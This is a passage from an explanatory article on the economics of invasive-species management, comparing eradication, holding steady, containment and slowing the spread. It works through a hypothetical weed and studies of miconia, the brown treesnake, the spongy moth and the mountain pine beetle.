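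The plants also breed between searches. Panetta and Timmins, in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, state that eradication requires removing plants faster than the population grows, at every population density. The example weed grows by 42% a year while it is rare, so a team that searches once a year must remove at least 30% of the plants each time to keep the population from growing. A team that removed half each year would take about twenty years to get from 1,000 plants to one, compared with ten if the weed did not breed. Dormant seeds in the soil would make eradication take even longer.

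The best-known figures on the cost of removing weeds come from California. In the eradication conference volume *Turning the tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn analysed 53 infestations of 18 weed species that the state's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. The department counted an infestation as eradicated once searchers had found no plants there for three years in a row. The areas below are gross areas, meaning all the land over which the weed was scattered.

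| Gross area at the start | Eradicated | Still under way | Average hours, eradicated | Average hours so far, under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 ha | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1–1 ha | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1–100 ha | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101–1,000 ha | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 ha | 0 | 4 | none | 42,751 |

Rejmánek and Pitcairn put the direct cost at about $96 per hour of work, including travel, herbicide and equipment. The average successful eradication therefore cost about $6,000 in the smallest size class and $177,000 in the 101–1,000 hectare class. The four largest infestations had cost about $4.1 million each and had not been eradicated.

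The three successes above 100 hectares are less encouraging than they look, because the net area, which is the land the department's crews treated, was only 0.20, 0.49 and 0.92 hectares. The crews searched large areas for a few small patches and worked about 3,400 hours for each hectare they treated. The example weed would be much harder to eradicate at the same size, because it fills every hectare it occupies.

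The table probably understates how many of these projects eventually succeeded, because an infestation that the department discovered in 1998 could not have met the three-year rule by 2000. However, the large unfinished projects had already taken nine times as many hours as the successful ones in the same class.

Rejmánek and Pitcairn conclude that, with a realistic amount of resources, eradicating a weed from more than 1,000 hectares is very unlikely. The Victorian Government cites the same limit from Panetta and Timmins. In the Californian data, the evidence for this limit is four infestations where eradication was unfinished. Rejmánek and Pitcairn also describe a near-exception in Australia, where a programme cleared the weed kochia from 98% of the affected properties, over a total of 3,277 hectares, in about 15,500 hours. They also think some larger infestations are worth attacking if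 the weed is harmful enough, at least to reduce and contain them. One programme in North and South Carolina cut the parasitic weed *Striga asiatica* from 20,000 square kilometres to 2,800 hectares of very light infestation, but it took 45 years and more than $250 million.

The limit also applies only to weeds. Veitch and Clout report that New Zealand was already removing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares. They consider mammals among the easier invaders to eradicate. Rats have no dormant stage like a buried seed, and an island's coast helps keep new ones out.

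Few other data are available to check the Californian figures. Hester, Odom and colleagues (2004), in *Eradication of Exotic Weeds in Australia*, could compare only 12 attempts. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* reports that agencies often prescribe eradication but seldom achieve it, and that full reviews of a single agency's programmes are rare. The shortage of published failures inflates the average return and hides part of the cost. The example weed would cost $2.7 million to clear at 500 hectares. If only one attempt in four succeeded and each cost the full amount, the average spending per success would be $10.8 million.

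### The cost of delay

Waiting adds to both damage and removal costs. Suppose the manager of the example weed finds it in year 10 but doesn't clear it until year 15. Removal then costs $1,135,000 instead of $365,000. At a 5% discount rate, the later bill is worth about $889,000 in year 10. The weed also does damage worth about $76,000 in the meantime. The delay therefore costs about $600,000, mostly because removal is more expensive.

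Ahmed, Hudgins and colleagues, in *Managing biological invasions*, set out to measure this "cost of inaction" from spending records. They circulated the work as a preprint and published a substantially revised model in 2022. The published model has four steps:

1. Without management, total damage follows an S-shaped curve over time. Yearly damage therefore rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero.
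2. Management begins after a delay. Yearly spending on it also rises and falls.
3. Each dollar of that spending prevents a certain amount of damage, which the model calls its efficiency. Efficiency can change over time, and management saves money only while it is above 1.
4. The total cost in any year is the remaining damage plus the spending on management. The cost of inaction is the total under a late start minus the total under an earlier one, summed over all years.

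They applied the model to *Aedes* mosquitoes, which spread dengue and other viruses, using worldwide cost records from 1921 to 2017. The first recorded spending on management was in 1976, 55 years after the first recorded damage. In the model, starting in 1976 instead of 1969 cost an extra $4.57 billion, and never acting would have cost $32.31 billion more than starting in 1969. The cost of inaction rose abruptly, from 1% of that $32.31 billion for a start about 53 years after the first recorded damage to 50% for a start about 60 years after it.

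The preprint by Ahmed and colleagues gave very different estimates. A 20-year delay would cost $842 million over 40 years, and never acting would cost $2.43 billion, less than a thirteenth of the published figure. The preprint's model subtracted management spending from damage, as if each dollar prevented exactly one dollar of loss, so the cost of inaction could never exceed the management budget. The published model, under which preventing one dollar of loss per dollar spent only breaks even, instead estimated efficiency from the data. The two versions use different periods and baselines, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

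Most of the damage figures for the first 73 years came from multi-year totals that the database had divided evenly between years. Ahmed and colleagues redistributed these totals as a series that grows every year, so the slow early rise is partly an assumption. They also removed the two largest management costs, $1.19 billion in 2012 and $0.67 billion in 2016, as outliers, which tends to make management look more efficient.

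The model adds dollars from different decades without discounting them. If the whole $4.57 billion had fallen in 2006, the year with the highest recorded damage, it would have been worth about $750 million in 1969 at a 5% discount rate. That could still have justified early action, since the modelled cost of the first year's management was about $0.11 million, though the programme became far more expensive later.

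The model probably understates the cost of delay in one respect, because it moves the same programme of spending to a later date, so a late start costs no more per year than an early one. For the example weed, growth in the removal bill made up almost 90% of the cost of waiting. Ahmed and colleagues present their mosquito figures as an illustration and ask readers to treat the model as conceptual.

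## Deciding whether to eradicate: the optimal-control model

Ahmed and colleagues compared different starting dates for a fixed programme of spending. A manager can also change the amount removed and the aim every year. An optimal-control model searches all of these options for the cheapest.

### Stating and solving the problem

Let N be the amount of the invader and D(N) the damage it does each year. G(N) is the yearly growth of the invader if nobody removes any, and c(N) is the cost of removing one unit when N units are present. The manager chooses h, the amount to remove each year, so the invader changes at the rate

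dN/dt = G(N) − h

The best policy is the one that minimizes the discounted sum of damage and removal cost over all future time:

total cost = ∫ e^(−δt) [D(N) + c(N)h] dt, from t = 0 to infinity

Here δ is the discount rate. The factor e^(−δt) discounts continuously instead of once a year, which makes little difference at 5%.

One option is to hold the invader at a constant size by removing exactly its growth each year. Suppose the manager starts with N₀ units, cuts the invader to N at once and holds it there. Burnett, Kaiser and colleagues (2006), in *Prevention, Eradication, and Containment of Invasive Species*, write the present value of this policy as

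V(N) = ∫ c(n) dn (from N to N₀) + [D(N) + c(N)G(N)] / δ

The first term is the cost of the initial cut. The second is the present value of the yearly damage and the yearly cost of removing regrowth, both of which continue forever. In this model, an immediate cut is cheaper than a gradual one because the unit cost of removal depends only on how much of the invader is present, and a gradual cut gives it time to breed.

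At the best size to hold, a small change in N makes no difference to V. Setting the derivative of V to zero and multiplying by δ gives the steady-state condition:

D′(N) + d/dN[c(N)G(N)] = δc(N)

Each term describes the effect of leaving one more unit of the invader in place. D′(N) is the extra damage that unit does every year. The middle term is the change in the yearly cost of removing regrowth. It can be positive, because a larger population usually grows by more, or negative, because individuals can be cheaper to find in a larger population. The right-hand side is the yearly interest on the money the manager saves by not removing the unit. If the left side is larger, the unit costs more to keep than to remove, and the manager should reduce the population further.

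The condition holds at any size where V is flat, which may be a local maximum as well as a local minimum. Even a local minimum may cost more than eradication or acceptance. Kaiser, Burnett and Roumasset (2019), in *Control of Invasive Species*, therefore compare the steady state with both alternatives before recommending it.

### Why a constant unit cost leads to all or nothing

For the example weed, leave the flat $200,000 aside for a moment, so that clearing a hectare costs $5,000 however many there are. The steady-state condition becomes

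200 + 1,750(1 − 2N/10,000) = 250

The 200 is the yearly damage per hectare, the 1,750 is the unit cost of $5,000 times the growth rate of 0.35, and the 250 is 5% interest on that unit cost. The solution is 4,857 hectares, just under half the suitable land.

The weed is most expensive to hold at 4,857 hectares, which is close to the size at which it spreads fastest. To hold it there, the manager would have to clear about 874 hectares every year for $4.4 million, and the remaining weed would still do almost $1 million of damage a year. These annual costs have a present value of $107 million. Eradicating the weed from the same size would cost $24.5 million, including the flat charge, and letting it spread would cause $36.5 million in damage.

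The best choice is either to eradicate the weed or to let it spread, because regrowth slows as the weed fills its range. Below 4,857 hectares, each extra hectare adds more than $250 a year to the cost of holding the weed, so the manager gains by removing hectares until none are left. Above 4,857 hectares, an extra hectare adds less than $250, and the manager does better to let the weed spread than to hold it. If damage accelerates sharply as the invader becomes denser, however, it may be better to hold the invader just below the density where this happens.

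Eradication may still be worthwhile above 4,857 hectares, because the condition compares small changes in size, while eradication removes the whole infestation and all its future growth. To find the size at which eradication stops being worthwhile, a manager has to compare the two totals.

### When to eradicate the example weed

The table includes the flat charge again. Damage avoided is the present value, at the date of eradication, of all the damage the weed would otherwise have done from then on. The last column is the sum of the damage before eradication and the cost of removal, both discounted to year 0.

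| Year of eradication | Area (hectares) | Removal cost | Damage avoided | Benefit-cost ratio | Total cost, valued at year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0.205 million | $11.1 million | 54 | $205,000 |
| 5 | 6 | $0.229 million | $14.2 million | 62 | $180,000 |
| 10 | 33 | $0.365 million | $18.3 million | 50 | $234,000 |
| 15 | 187 | $1.14 million | $23.4 million | 21 | $595,000 |
| 20 | 988 | $5.14 million | $29.5 million | 5.7 | $2.15 million |
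| 25 | 3,869 | $19.5 million | $35.4 million | 1.8 | $6.55 million |
| 30 | 7,841 | $39.4 million | $38.8 million | 0.98 | $11.24 million |
| Never | | | | | $11.10 million |

The damage avoided rises with time because the years of heavy damage get closer, but it cannot rise much above $40 million, the present value of losing $2 million a year forever. Removal cost keeps rising for longer. It exceeds the damage avoided when the weed covers about 7,700 hectares, shortly before year 30, and from then on accepting the weed is cheaper than eradicating it.

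That limit is sensitive to the discount rate and to the chance of failure. At a discount rate of 2%, the damage from a fully occupied range has a present value of $100 million, while clearing all 10,000 hectares would cost $50.2 million, so eradication would be worthwhile at any size. If only one attempt in four succeeded, and failed attempts left the weed as it was, every ratio in the table would fall by three-quarters. The limit would then drop from 7,700 hectares to about 1,500, much closer to the 1,000 hectares above which Panetta and Timmins think eradication is very unlikely.

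Eradication is cheapest around year 5, when the weed covers almost 6 hectares. In year 0, waiting a year saves $10,250, the 5% interest on $205,000. During that year the weed spreads over about another third of a hectare, which adds roughly $1,750 to the later bill, and does about $200 of damage. Waiting is therefore cheaper at first. The added cost and damage grow as the weed spreads, and at about 6 hectares they match the interest saved. Nearly all of that interest comes from the flat charge. Without it, clearing would cost only $5,000 a hectare, and the manager should eradicate the weed at once.

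Waiting until year 5 instead of acting in year 0 saves about $24,500, or 12%. A manager who planned to wait could easily lose more than that:

- Acting in year 10 would cost $29,000 more than acting at once, and acting in year 15 would cost $390,000 more.
- If the growth rate were 0.5 a year instead of 0.35, a five-year wait would cost slightly more than immediate eradication.
- Surveys costing more than about $5,500 a year would use up the whole saving, and without surveys the manager would not know how large the weed had become.

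Few managers will face this choice, because they would have to find the weed while it covered less than 6 hectares. A manager who discovers it in year 10 has already passed the cheapest date for clearing it and should do so as soon as possible.

### Unit costs that rise as the invader gets rare

A steady state can be the best policy when the last individuals are much more expensive to remove than the first. Burnett and colleagues found such a case in miconia, a Central American tree planted in Hawaii as an ornamental. Dense stands cover about two-thirds of Tahiti, all descended from a single specimen that a botanical garden received in 1937. The seeds can survive in the soil for at least ten years, and seedlings grow in places that crews struggle to reach.

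Burnett and colleagues set the growth rate at 0.3 a year, the carrying capacity at 100 million trees and the discount rate at 2%. They estimated damage at $3.77 per tree per year, based on what households would pay to save endangered birds and on losses of groundwater and water quality. Killing a tree costs $13.39 once a crew has found it. Finding it costs $1 billion divided by N^1.66, where N is the number of trees in the state. That is less than 50 cents per tree at the estimated population of 436,000, and about $10,500 at a population of 1,000.

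The formulas give the yearly cost of holding miconia at different sizes:

| Trees | Removed per year | Cost per tree removed | Yearly removal cost | Yearly damage | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | $10,485 | $3.15 million | $4,000 | $3.15 million |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | $242 | $727,000 | $38,000 | $765,000 |
| 31,295 | 9,400 | $48 | $449,000 | $118,000 | $567,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | $18 | $551,000 | $377,000 | $928,000 |

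Burnett and colleagues calculate that 31,295 trees is the best number to hold steady. At that size, one more tree does $3.77 of extra damage a year, but it also makes the others easier to find, which cuts the yearly removal cost by $2.81. Keeping it therefore costs a net 96 cents a year, the same as 2% interest on the $48 it would cost to remove. With fewer trees, searching becomes so expensive that the manager gains by letting some grow back. With more trees, damage and regrowth outweigh the savings on searching.

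The calculation also suggests that Hawaii was spending too little to make progress. In 2003 managers spent a little over $1 million and removed about 72,000 trees, while a population of 436,000 growing at 30% a year would add about 130,000. Burnett and colleagues estimate that continuing to spend $1 million a year would have a present-value cost of $12.4 billion, almost all of it damage, because the trees would fill most of their range. Spending $2 million a year would roughly hold the population where it was, at a total cost of $190 million. Under the best policy, managers would spend more than $6 million at the start and about $449,000 a year afterwards, at a total cost of $36 million.

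Burnett and colleagues did not really test eradication, because their formula puts the cost of finding the last miconia tree at $1 billion and the cost of eradication at infinity. They consider this realistic for a species with long-lived seeds and remote habitat. But no one has tried to find the last miconia tree in Hawaii, and the $1 billion figure is extrapolated from the far larger populations that managers have worked with.

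The flat charge in the weed example is a cruder version of the same rise in cost. If a manager could hold the weed at one hectare without paying the charge, clearing and damage would cost $1,950 a year. That has a present value of $39,000, far below the $205,000 cost of eradication. Holding would stay cheaper than eradicating up to about 6 hectares. But the manager would need to know that no plants were growing anywhere else, and the $200,000 charge pays for that search. The results for the weed therefore treat holding a tiny patch as impossible.

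### Conditions for eradicating at once, gradually or never

In *The Economics of Controlling a Biological Invasion*, Olson and Roy (2003) derived general conditions for eradication without assuming specific formulas for growth, damage or cost. In each period of their model, the manager removes part of the invasion, and the remainder does damage and then grows. Within a period, each further unit removed costs more than the last, so a crash programme can be more expensive than a gradual one. Removing a given amount costs less when the invasion is larger.

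For a very small invasion, the main test compares the cost c of removing one unit now with

D′(0) + ρ × c × f′(0)

D′(0) is the damage one unit does in a period. The discount factor ρ is the value today of a dollar next period, and f′(0) is the number of units that one unit grows into by then. The sum is the manager's cost of leaving the unit for one more period and then removing it and its offspring.

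Olson and Roy distinguish three outcomes:

- *Eventual eradication.* If c is less than the sum, and some control is worthwhile at every small size, then there is a size below which the best policy shrinks the invasion every period until it is gone.
- *Immediate eradication.* The manager should remove everything in one period if even the last unit of the crash programme costs less than the damage it would do plus a lower bound on the later costs it would cause. If that last unit costs more than D′(0) + ρ × c × f′(0), some of the invasion should remain for the time being.
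- *No eradication.* If c is greater than the sum, the manager should leave a sufficiently small invasion alone, and eradication is never the best policy from any starting size. This result requires the cost of removing another unit to depend more on how much the manager removes than on the size of the invasion.

The example weed grows by 42% a year while it is rare. Clearing a hectare costs $5,000 now, while leaving it for a year costs $200 in damage plus $5,000 × 1.42 ÷ 1.05 in later clearing, or about $6,960. A small infestation is therefore worth eradicating. If the weed grew by only 2% a year and did $100 of damage per hectare, leaving a hectare for a year would cost $4,957, which is less than clearing it now, so the manager should leave it alone.

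When an invader grows faster than the discount rate, the sum exceeds c even if the damage is close to zero, so fast growth makes early removal more urgent. Olson and Roy point out that this reverses the usual result for valuable species. Fast growth protects a fish stock from a profit-seeking owner, because leaving the fish in the sea yields a higher return than selling them and banking the money.

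Whether eradication is the best choice can also depend on the size of the invasion. Olson and Roy show that it may be best for a small invasion but not for a large one, as with the example weed, and that it could be best for small and large invasions but not for medium ones. The second pattern is possible because removal gets cheaper per unit as an invasion grows.

If unit costs fall steeply enough with size, the best policy may be to leave the invader alone until it becomes cheap to find, cut it back hard, and then leave it alone again. In the published version, *Controlling a biological invasion* (2007), Olson and Roy also find that the best amount of control need not rise steadily with the size of the invasion. They suggest that such cycles may help explain why some agencies alternate between inaction and intense control. But neglect followed by a public outcry would produce the same pattern,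 so the pattern is weak evidence that an agency is following a least-cost plan.

These conditions leave out two features of many real invasions. Olson and Roy assume no fixed costs, so their results do not cover the example weed's flat charge or the five-year wait it produces. They also assume that an eradicated species never returns. Burnett and colleagues show how much new arrivals can matter in a second Hawaiian case, the brown treesnake, which has wiped out most of the native forest birds on Guam. If seven snakes were already in Hawaii and no more could arrive, eradication would be the best policy, at a cost of $2.09 million. Once they allow for new arrivals, keeping the islands free of snakes costs $51.9 million, and holding the population at three costs $17.8 million. But three is an illustrative value for the population at which further arrivals stop mattering. When they raise that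 value to 28, the best population falls to two.

### Miconia on four islands

Kaiser and colleagues repeated the miconia calculation for each Hawaiian island separately. They based search costs on the area of suitable habitat and the length of roads and trails that crews could use to reach it. They also varied two assumptions. In one variation, the damage per tree rises as the trees become more numerous, instead of staying constant. In the other, searching for the last tree costs $1 per acre of habitat instead of $1,000.

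| Island | Trees at the time | Best number, main case | Best number, accelerating damage | Best number, cheap search for last tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kauai | 1,540 | 9,171 | 20,009 | 0 |
| Oahu | 6,890 | 5,495 | 12,833 | 0 |
| Maui | 111,050 | 8,901 | 18,787 | 0 |
| Hawaii | 315,000 | 39,937 | 56,895 | 0 |

In the main case, the best policy is to reduce the number of trees on Oahu, Maui and Hawaii and let it increase on Kauai. Kauai and Maui have almost the same target, so the opposite advice comes mostly from their different starting populations. Finding and killing a tree on Kauai would cost about $1,190 with only 1,540 trees there, but about $80 with 9,171. Kaiser and colleagues therefore recommend waiting until the trees are common enough to find, and then removing the growth each year. In the published version, *Economic lessons from control efforts for an invasive species*, Burnett,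 Kaiser and Roumasset (2007) also attribute Kauai's exception to its lower tree density and higher search costs.

Following this advice saves far more on Maui than on Oahu. On Maui, the best policy has a present-value cost of $17.2 million, compared with $73.5 million for holding the trees at their existing number. On Oahu, the two policies cost $10.4 million and $10.5 million, so a manager would lose almost nothing by holding the population steady. Doing nothing would cost billions of dollars on either island.

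The advice for Oahu is also the least secure. With accelerating damage, the island's best population is almost double the existing one, and the advice changes from reducing the trees to letting them grow. The advice for Maui and Hawaii does not change, because each island has several times more trees than its best population under either assumption about damage.

Controlling miconia would still cost less than accepting it even if the damage estimates were much too high. Kaiser and colleagues used an estimate that an average household would pay $31 a year to save a bird species, and they assumed that miconia threatens half of the endangered birds on each island. Both figures are rough, but damage per tree would have to be about 240 to 530 times lower, depending on the island, before acceptance became as cheap as control.

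The cost of finding the last trees affects the result much more. When Kaiser and colleagues lowered it, eradication became the best policy on every island, including Kauai. They think the lower cost is unlikely because wind and birds spread the seeds too widely for crews to search only a small area.

Burnett and colleagues report that Maui spent about $1 million to remove 69,000 trees, or $14.50 a tree, and Oahu spent $321,000 to remove 1,100, or $290 a tree. Neither cost formula fits both islands. The main formula matches the Maui figure but gives only $64 a tree for Oahu. The formula with the cheaper last tree gives $133 for Maui, which is far too high, and $359 for Oahu, which is much closer. The Maui records provide little information about the cost of removing the last few trees. The Oahu data come from a much smaller population, so they are more relevant to the choice between eradicating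 the trees and holding them, and the main formula, which rules out eradication, fits them less well.

Kaiser and colleagues also set no limit on how many trees crews can remove in a year, so the best policy is always to reach the target as fast as possible. On Hawaii, that would mean removing about 275,000 trees at once. With a limit, the population might settle at the size where growth equals the most that crews can remove, and the manager would have to compare the cost of that outcome with the alternatives.

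A single target for a whole island also does not account for differences within it. Burnett, Kaiser and Roumasset (2007), in *Invasive Species Control over Space and Time*, mapped miconia on Oahu along with the water supplies and the habitats of endangered birds, plants, snails and insects that it threatens. They found that the best number of miconia trees varies by location.

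## Deciding whether to contain: the cost of holding a boundary

The models so far describe an invader only by its total amount. To hold that amount steady, a manager has to remove new growth wherever it occurs. At its year-20 size of 988 hectares, the example weed adds about 312 hectares a year. Clearing them would cost $1.56 million a year, and the remaining hectares would still do almost $200,000 of damage a year. The present value of clearing and damage together is about $35 million, compared with $29.5 million for doing nothing.

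A manager who has mapped the weed can do better, because a solid patch expands only at its edge. The damage grows with the patch's area, but the barrier only needs to be as long as the perimeter, and a patch of the same shape with four times the area has only twice the perimeter. Suppose that patrolling and clearing one kilometre of barrier costs $10,000 a year, and that the weed never gets past it. A round patch of 988 hectares has a perimeter of 11.1 kilometres, so the barrier costs $111,000 a year, and the weed inside it does $198,000 of damage a year. Both continue indefinitely, so at a 5% discount rate their present value is $309,000 ÷ 0.05, or about $6.2 million.

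The table repeats the calculation for other years. Each sum is a present value at the date in the first column.

| Year | Area (hectares) | Perimeter (km) | Barrier and damage inside | Eradication | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 2.0 | $0.54 million | $0.37 million | $18.3 million |
| 20 | 988 | 11.1 | $6.2 million | $5.1 million | $29.5 million |
| 25 | 3,869 | 22.0 | $19.9 million | $19.5 million | $35.4 million |
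| 28 | 6,433 | 28.4 | $31.4 million | $32.4 million | $37.8 million |
| 30 | 7,841 | 31.4 | $37.6 million | $39.4 million | $38.8 million |
| 40 | 9,918 | 35.3 | $46.7 million | $49.8 million | $40.0 million |

Containment is the cheapest option only when the weed covers between about 4,600 and 8,100 hectares, a range it passes through in less than five years. Each infested hectare left inside the barrier suffers damage worth $4,000 in present value but would cost $5,000 to clear, so leaving it saves $1,000. The patch has to be large before these savings cover the cost of the barrier. Beyond 8,100 hectares, too little clean land remains to justify protecting it. If the weed did more than $250 of damage per hectare a year, leaving a hectare infested would cost more than clearing it, and containment would not be the cheapest option at any size.

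Even inside the band, containment saves at most about $1.7 million, or 4%, compared with the next-best option. The saving disappears if the barrier costs more than about $12,700 per kilometre, and a 5% yearly chance of a breach that ends the programme would halve the saving. The calculation also favours a barrier around patches smaller than about 9 hectares, but only because it omits the cost of searching for plants elsewhere.

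### How the shape of the land changes the answer

A single round patch is the cheapest to contain, because a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area. If the same 988 hectares lay in ten equal round patches, the barriers would total 35 kilometres and the cost of containment would rise from $6.2 million to $11 million. Eradication would still cost about $5.1 million, if the manager knew where all ten patches were.

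A manager who chooses containment should usually clear small outlying patches first. Clearing a one-hectare patch costs $5,000 if a crew is already working nearby, while leaving it in place and holding a boundary around it costs about $75,000.

Coasts and mountains have the opposite effect. Suppose the weed has covered 988 of the 1,100 suitable hectares on a peninsula, and a neck of land 2 kilometres wide joins the peninsula to the rest of its range. The manager could give up the last 112 hectares and guard only the neck. The damage and the barrier would then cost at most $240,000 a year, a present value of $4.8 million, compared with $5.1 million for eradication. In open country, the weed would have to cover more than four times the area before containment cost less than eradication. It can therefore make sense to let an invader spread a little further, to a line that is cheap to hold.

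### Seeds, buffers and breaches

A real barrier needs width as well as length because seeds travel. Fletcher, Westcott and colleagues (2015), in *Managing breaches of containment and eradication of invasive plant populations*, model a round infestation of radius r, which they call the occupied zone. A buffer of width d surrounds it, where d is the distance managers expect seeds to travel. Plants in the occupied zone produce seed, and crews must remove any seedling in the buffer before it can produce seed too.

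Under eradication, crews search both zones every year until the last seed in the soil has died, which takes s years. Under containment they search only the buffer, but they do so forever. If searching and clearing a square metre costs c, the yearly bills are

eradication: cπ(r + d)², for s years

containment: cπ[(r + d)² − r²], forever

The present values of the two programmes are equal at a critical radius

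r* = d / ((1 + δ)^(s/2) − 1)

where δ is the discount rate. Eradication is cheaper below this radius and containment is cheaper above it. The cost per square metre cancels out, so a manager needs only the size of the infestation, the dispersal distance, the life of the seeds and the discount rate. With a buffer of 100 metres and a discount rate of 5%, the formula gives:

| Life of seeds in the soil | Critical radius | Area of the occupied zone |
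|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2,000 m | 1,257 ha |
| 5 years | 771 m | 187 ha |
| 10 years | 362 m | 41 ha |
| 20 years | 159 m | 8 ha |
| 30 years | 93 m | 3 ha |

Containment compares better with eradication when seeds are long-lived, because they prolong eradication without adding to the cost of the buffer, and worse when seeds disperse far, because the buffer must be wider. For an infestation that has only just spread by one dispersal distance (r = d), containment is cheaper only if the seeds survive at least 29 years at a 5% discount rate, or about half that at 10%.

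The formula counts only the cost of management, but containment also leaves the occupied zone infested. Including the damage there can make eradication cheaper even where the formula favours containment. Clearing a hectare for five years costs about 22% as much, in present value, as clearing it forever. If the weed's yearly damage per hectare is more than 22% of the yearly cost of searching and clearing that hectare, eradication is cheaper at every size. If the seeds live for 20 years, the threshold is 62%. Below these thresholds containment can still be cheaper, but an infestation of a harmful weed would have to be larger than the critical radius.

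Fletcher and colleagues were mainly interested in what to do when an eradication programme suffers a setback. Of the 20 national weed plans that Australia released in 2000, 18 mentioned containment, and the government added it to the other two in 2012. Many plans treat it as the automatic fallback if eradication fails. The model distinguishes six kinds of breach:

| What happens | Consequence for eradication | Could containment now be cheaper? |
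|---|---|---|
| A plant seeds in the occupied zone | The wait for seeds to die starts again | No |
| A plant seeds in the buffer | The occupied radius grows by up to d, and the wait starts again | Yes, in borderline cases |
| That plant's seeds land beyond the buffer, but crews remove the seedlings | Same as above | Yes, in borderline cases |
| Seeds land beyond the buffer because managers underestimated d, but crews remove the seedlings | The buffer must be wider | No |
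| A plant seeds just beyond the buffer | The occupied radius grows by up to 2d, and the wait starts again | Yes, in borderline cases |
| A plant seeds far away | A separate eradication begins there | No |

Containment becomes cheaper only if the breach pushes the occupied zone past the critical radius, which is 771 metres for the weed with five-year seeds. If a plant seeds at the outer edge of the buffer when the radius is 500 metres, the radius grows to 600 metres and eradication is still cheaper. If the same breach happens at 700 metres, the radius grows to 800 metres and the manager should consider containment. Switching to containment is especially unattractive if managers underestimated how far the seeds travel, because a containment programme spends money only on the buffer.

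The model treats each breach as one-off bad luck in a sound programme, though Fletcher and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller analysis would include the chance of repeated breaches. A failed eradication may instead be a sign that crews cannot find the plants in time. That would weaken the case for containment as well as for continuing to eradicate, because the same crews would have to find every seedling in the buffer. *A review and refinement of the concept of containment* argues that breaches are inevitable because dispersal is partly random, and that a containment programme needs the capacity to eradicate whatever becomes established outside.

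The choice can vary from place to place. Reviewers of the long-running programme against the weed lion's tail in a northern Queensland national park recommended eradicating some of the smaller infestations and containing the larger ones. Managers can also attack plants in the occupied zone so that fewer seeds reach the buffer. *Beyond fecundity control* (Panetta and Cacho, 2012) concludes that containment depends much more on this when managers cannot control how the seeds travel and are unlikely to detect new plants.

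### Slowing a front instead of stopping it

The weed example considers only a barrier that stops the weed completely or no barrier at all. In practice, managers can pay less for a barrier that lets some of the weed through. Sharov and Liebhold (1998), in *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones*, let the manager choose the speed of spread, which can be the natural speed, a slower one, zero, or a negative speed that drives the invader back. They look for the speed with the highest present value of net benefits.

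Net benefit can peak at both eradication and slowing the spread, so the manager has to compare the two peaks. As the infested area grows, the best policy changes from eradication to slowing the spread and then to doing nothing. Lower damage per hectare or a higher discount rate shifts the best policy in the same direction. Stopping the spread completely can be the best policy only if there is a natural barrier.

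Slowing a pest can be better than stopping it because even a temporary slowdown has a lasting benefit. Suppose a pest advances 10 kilometres a year along a straight front and does $500 of damage a year on each square kilometre it occupies. Halving its speed for one year leaves the front 5 kilometres behind where it would have been, and the gap remains even if control then ends. This keeps 5 square kilometres free of the pest at every later date for each kilometre of front. At a 5% discount rate, the benefit is 5 × $500 ÷ 0.05 = $50,000 per kilometre of front.

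Stopping the pest for a year would be worth $100,000, and halving its speed would be worth $50,000. If halving its speed costs $15,000, the net gain is $35,000. Stopping it would require crews to find every stray colony, and if that costs $120,000, the net loss is $20,000. The manager should therefore slow the pest and accept that it will eventually arrive.

The benefit shrinks gradually as the pest runs out of new land. If the front would reach the end of the suitable land in 14 years, halving its speed for a year would still be worth about $25,000. This fits Sharov and Liebhold's finding that slowing the spread can pay even when only a relatively small area remains uninfested.

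The model was applied to the spongy moth, formerly called the gypsy moth, whose caterpillars strip the leaves from hardwood trees. The moth escaped near Boston in the late 1860s. Females in North America cannot fly, and caterpillars on their own would extend the range by only about 2 kilometres a year. Between 1960 and 1990 the range expanded by about 21 kilometres a year, mostly because people carried egg masses on vehicles, outdoor furniture and nursery plants. These eggs start colonies ahead of the front, and the colonies grow and merge with it.

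Sharov, Leonard and colleagues (2002), in *Slow the Spread*, describe the US programme that attacks these colonies. It works in a band 100 kilometres wide along the whole front, from Wisconsin to North Carolina:

1. Crews set traps 2 kilometres apart, baited with the scent that females use to attract males.
2. Where the traps catch moths, crews return the next year with traps every half kilometre to find the edges of the colony.
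3. In the third year, aircraft treat the colony. They usually drop plastic flakes that release the same scent, so that males cannot find females. This costs about $17 an acre, compared with $26 to $28 for a double application of a bacterial insecticide.

At the time, the programme used about 80,000 traps and treated about 275,000 acres a year, 0.5% of the project area. It cost just under $11 million a year, or about $5,000 per kilometre of front. Sharov and colleagues expected it to cut the area the moth invades each year from 40,400 square kilometres to 20,200 or less, at a cost of about $540 for each square kilometre kept free of the moth.

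This is cheap because the moth would need at least another century to fill its potential range, so each square kilometre kept free of the moth by one year's work brings a lasting benefit. At a 5% discount rate, the programme would break even if the moth did only about $27 of damage a year per square kilometre.

In a 1996 analysis, Sharov and colleagues put the benefits at three times the cost or more, but this was a forecast made three years before the programme covered the whole front. There is better evidence that the moth's advance slowed. In the mountains of Virginia and West Virginia, it fell from 21–26 kilometres a year to about 8 after crews began treating isolated colonies, close to what a model had predicted. But this before-and-after comparison covers only one region and has no untreated area alongside it, and several of the people who reported it also worked on the programme.

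### Planning several years ahead

A barrier programme that cannot afford to treat every colony has to choose which ones to treat. *The value of looking ahead* (Hudgins, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) examines this choice for the mountain pine beetle, which is native to western North America. Warmer winters have helped the beetle spread beyond its historical range, including across the Rockies into Alberta's boreal forest. Between 2004 and 2017, Alberta spent about CAD 500 million removing some 1.5 million infested trees. The paper cites estimates that this slowed the spread by up to 60% and brought benefits of CAD 14 million a year. Spending averaged about CAD 36 million a year, so the programme paid for itself only if the benefit figure is net of costs.

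Alberta and neighbouring Saskatchewan ranked sites by the number of infested trees, how susceptible the stand was and its connections to other stands within 5 kilometres. But beetles can travel tens or hundreds of kilometres during an outbreak, so those from a site with few connections nearby may still start many distant colonies.

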